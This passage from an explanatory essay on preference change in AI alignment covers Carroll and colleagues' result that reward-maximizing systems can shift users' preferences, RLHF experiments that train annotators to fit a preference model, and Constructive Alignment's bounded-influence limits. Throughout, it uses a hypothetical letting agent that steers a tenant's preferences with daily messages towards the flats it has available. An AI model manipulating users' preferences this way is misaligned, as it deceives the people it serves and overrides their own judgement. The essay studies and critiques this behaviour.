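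Shortening the period over which a system plans rules out influence that takes many steps or brings benefits only slowly, but it doesn't reliably prevent influence that brings an immediate gain. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system that judges outcomes by a person's preferences at the time will change those preferences if this permanently raises the average reward and the system plans far enough ahead. Any initial loss of reward becomes negligible over a long enough period. Clickbait has the opposite pattern, in which clicks rise at first and trust falls later, and YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid it.

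*ParetoUD*, which Carroll and colleagues propose, is the most cautious of the eight objectives they compare. It allows a plan only if the plan scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then excludes any remaining plan if another remaining plan scores higher under some of those reward functions and no lower under the rest.

Suppose that without the agent the tenant would have found a flat that scores 5 for each six months, or 10 for the year, under both the original and the changed preferences. The near flat fails because it scores only 6 for the year under the changed preferences, and the far flat fails because it scores only 4 under the original ones. The middle flat passes, with 12 under the original preferences and 18 under the changed ones. But if the tenant's own find had scored 6.5 for each six months, or 13 for the year,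 under the original preferences, the middle flat would fail too, and the agent would have to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their rule will often have this result.

### Changing the annotators to fit the model

Developers can also influence people's answers deliberately. Knox and colleagues had found that people judge clips of a delivery van more by regret (the quality of the decisions) than by partial return (the points earned during the clip). In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit whichever preference model the developer had chosen, rather than choosing a model that fits people better.

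As in Knox and colleagues' experiment, participants first learned the points and practised driving. They then compared pairs of paths under one of three interventions, each with a control group:

- *Showing the scores.* The screen displayed each path's partial return or regret, but didn't tell people to use it. There were about 40 people in each group.
- *Training.* People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised judging paths by it, with feedback. There were ten in each group.
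- *Rewording.* Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret). There were nine in each group.

In two follow-up experiments, the researchers tested whether training carried over to a new task with a spaceship, and tried rewording the question in a world where tunnels sent the van to random places. Because chance can make a good decision turn out badly, they added a third model, which judges a path by how much it improved the van's prospects, including the effects of luck.

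| Intervention | Did the answers fit the intended model better? | Did a system trained on them drive better? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the scores | Yes, for both models | Yes, for both |
| Training, same task | Yes, for both | Yes for regret, no for partial return |
| Training, new task | Only for partial return | Yes, for both |
| Rewording | Reliably only for partial return | Yes, for both |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Not reliably for either model | Yes for prospects, mixed for regret |

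Showing people the scores worked, but this is the least informative result. The display relied on the true points, which a developer wouldn't know, so a system that learned from these answers was partly recovering what the experimenters had put on the screen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this method only as a proof of concept.

The failures are more informative about what interface design can do. People trained to use partial return followed it closely, but systems that learned from their answers drove badly. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, which can leave the objective undetermined however many answers people give. People trained to use regret didn't apply it more in the new task, where they reported more trouble concentrating than the partial-return group did. But the control group's answers already fitted the regret model fairly well, which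 left less room for improvement. In the world with tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to the van's prospects reliably moved answers towards regret instead. Rewording a question may therefore change the answers in ways the developer didn't intend.

The training and rewording results come from only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests treat each answer as separate evidence, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results a lot. The researchers also judged the improvements in driving by comparing curves, without a formal test.

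### Measurement or manufacture

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people use their reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. This is plausible for the van task because everyone had learned the scoring beforehand, so there was a correct objective to express. Teaching people to answer in a particular way could then help them report that objective without changing it.

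It is less plausible when people have no such objective, as with the replies to someone whose marriage is failing. People may favour the more comforting reply if the developer asks which has better immediate outcomes, but the more candid one if asked which reflects better decision-making. Each set of answers could fit its intended model very well, yet the two sets would produce different chatbots.

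The same could happen to the tenant. The agent's formula for flats gives every minute saved the same value, but the tenant may mind the last ten minutes of a 50-minute journey far more than the first ten. If the agent teaches the tenant to multiply minutes by a fixed rate before answering, the answers will fit the formula perfectly, but only because the tenant has stopped expressing something they care about.

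A good fit to annotators' answers therefore can't show whether they already had the objective or the training helped to create it. A better test would train two groups of annotators to use different preference models, learn a reward function from each group's answers with the matching model, and compare the behavior that each reward function scores highest. If both groups are expressing the same objective in different ways, the results should roughly agree. If one reward function leads to a comforting chatbot and the other to a candid one, the training has probably helped to create the objective.

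Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting several kinds of answers because each can supply information the others lack. Answers based on partial return show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. But a system can combine these answers into one objective only if they all reflect the same objective, so it would first need to compare them to check that they do.

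### A building code for preferences

One response is to accept that interviewers help build the preferences they record, and to ask them to do it well. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) compares the task to architecture rather than archaeology, because the interviewer builds a set of values instead of uncovering one. It describes faults that can occur during construction and offers a "building code" of guidelines for avoiding them.

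One of these faults is solving the wrong problem. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite Payne and colleagues' point that people often choose badly because they consider options or objectives that wouldn't matter most to them on reflection. The tenant began this way, weighing rent against travel time and thinking about noise only after seeing the bus depot. Bond and colleagues add that people who overlook an objective may ignore information that would distinguish the options. An agent should therefore help the tenant list what matters before it asks about trade-offs.

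A preference is well built if the person forms it without such faults, using the objectives they would consider most important on reflection. It can't be judged by whether it matches an existing value, since there may be none to match. Payne and colleagues add that the code has to depend on whether the purpose is design or prediction. If the agent is only predicting which flat the tenant would choose alone, it should leave the tenant's oversights in place, but if it is choosing a flat for the tenant to live in, it should try to correct them.

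*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* puts the idea into practice in three stages. People learn the methods, practise them on a familiar decision, and then think more deliberately as they apply them to the decision that matters. The researchers tried this with two managers of oyster habitats, hoping to avoid the prominence effect, and the managers' weights appeared free of it. A test with only two people shows little more than that the procedure is workable, and another equally careful interview might still have produced different weights.

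A building code for interviews could prevent some steering. If it required every tenant to consider both rent and travel time, in random order, the letting agent couldn't improve its ratings by always asking about rent first. But it wouldn't cover the messages the agent sends every morning for the next six months.

### Governing how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran designed Constructive Alignment for this longer relationship. Like Carroll and colleagues, they make preferences part of the state, but they add the person's beliefs and divide preferences into layers, from immediate wants through practical goals and personal commitments to abstract values. They also separate the system's actions from the *interaction structure*, which is how the system presents information, frames options and asks questions. If the tenant's preferences change, this separation helps in telling whether the change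 came from something the agent learned to do or from the format its designers gave it.

In their proposal, the system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers, such as working longer hours to support a family and hardly seeing them.
- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by their preferences at the end.
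- *Bounded influence* limits how far the system moves the person's preferences from where they would otherwise have been.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors behind the person's preferences do not grow on average.
- *Empowerment* requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

The far flat with daily messages is a useful test. By the end, the tenant rates it 10 out of 10, so it satisfies reflective endorsement, which has the same weakness as judging by final preferences. If the messages contain only well-chosen truths about trains, the plan may satisfy epistemic integrity too. Bounded influence therefore has to do most of the work. Its formula compares the person's average preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

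Δ(*t*) = distance between average θ at time *t* with the system and with the baseline

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every *t*, and the sum of all Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*

Suppose the tenant would keep valuing a minute at £12 without the messages, but the messages lower this to £11, £10 and £9 over three months. The distances are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If δ is 4, the plan breaks the second limit when *B* is 5 but satisfies both limits when *B* is 10.

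As written, the formula has two gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit the speed of change, but it limits only the distance from the baseline, so an overnight fall from £12 to £9 would satisfy it if a gradual one did. The formula also compares averages, so if an agent pushes the value up to £16 or down to £8 with equal chances, the average is still £12 and the measured distance is zero. Both gaps look easy to close, the first by limiting the change from one step to the next, and the second by averaging the distances instead of measuring the distance between averages.

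Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. The agent has changed the tenant's preferences a lot if the baseline is a quiet year without messages, but it may have hardly changed them if the baseline is a year with a flatmate who loves trains.

### Who decides which changes are legitimate

Both responses still need someone to decide which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran largely concede this, writing that once a model includes preference change, it doesn't determine what alignment requires without "further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements." They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence, because respecting their agency may require intervening. They criticise ParetoUD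 because doing nothing always satisfies it, but their own limits avoid this problem only if someone chooses numbers that leave room for action.

The question remains even if a building code applies to the process instead of the result, because the code's standard refers to what people would consider most important on reflection. A tenant who reconsiders the matching rent first can end up preferring a different flat from one who reconsiders the choice first, and if both interviews follow the code, both results satisfy it. Whoever writes the code also decides which objectives an interviewer should bring up and which count as distractions.

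Better mathematics won't settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's judgement of the same model can change with the story attached to it. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which he hates at first and then loves, the rewards can stay the same, but many people would now approve of the influence. Their judgement changes because of facts about pianos and conspiracy theories that the model leaves out.

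The system could ask people in advance which changes they would accept. Alice gave this kind of answer when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. But people may construct these answers too. And if the assistant always obeys Alice's instruction, it holds her to a decision she made during a health scare. If it lets her cancel the instruction, it again has a reason to talk her into cancelling.

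It also matters who sets the limits. Carroll and colleagues find these problems even for a system designed solely for its users' welfare, and note that commercial pressure will often conflict with that aim. A letting company with empty flats on the edge of the city would have reason to choose a large *B*. Outsiders can at least dispute a written code or a published budget, whereas training an agent on ratings involves the same kind of decision without anyone stating it.

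Developers can prevent some steering without agreeing on a full theory of legitimate change. The letting agent's developer could randomise the order of its questions instead of setting it through training, and score each flat against the preferences the tenant gave before seeing any of the agent's suggestions. The questions would still influence tenants, but the agent would no longer gain by steering them towards the flats it had available. Because this method judges by initial preferences, it carries the risk of lock-in that Bob's case illustrates. That risk is small in an afternoon's search but much larger with an assistant used for ten years.
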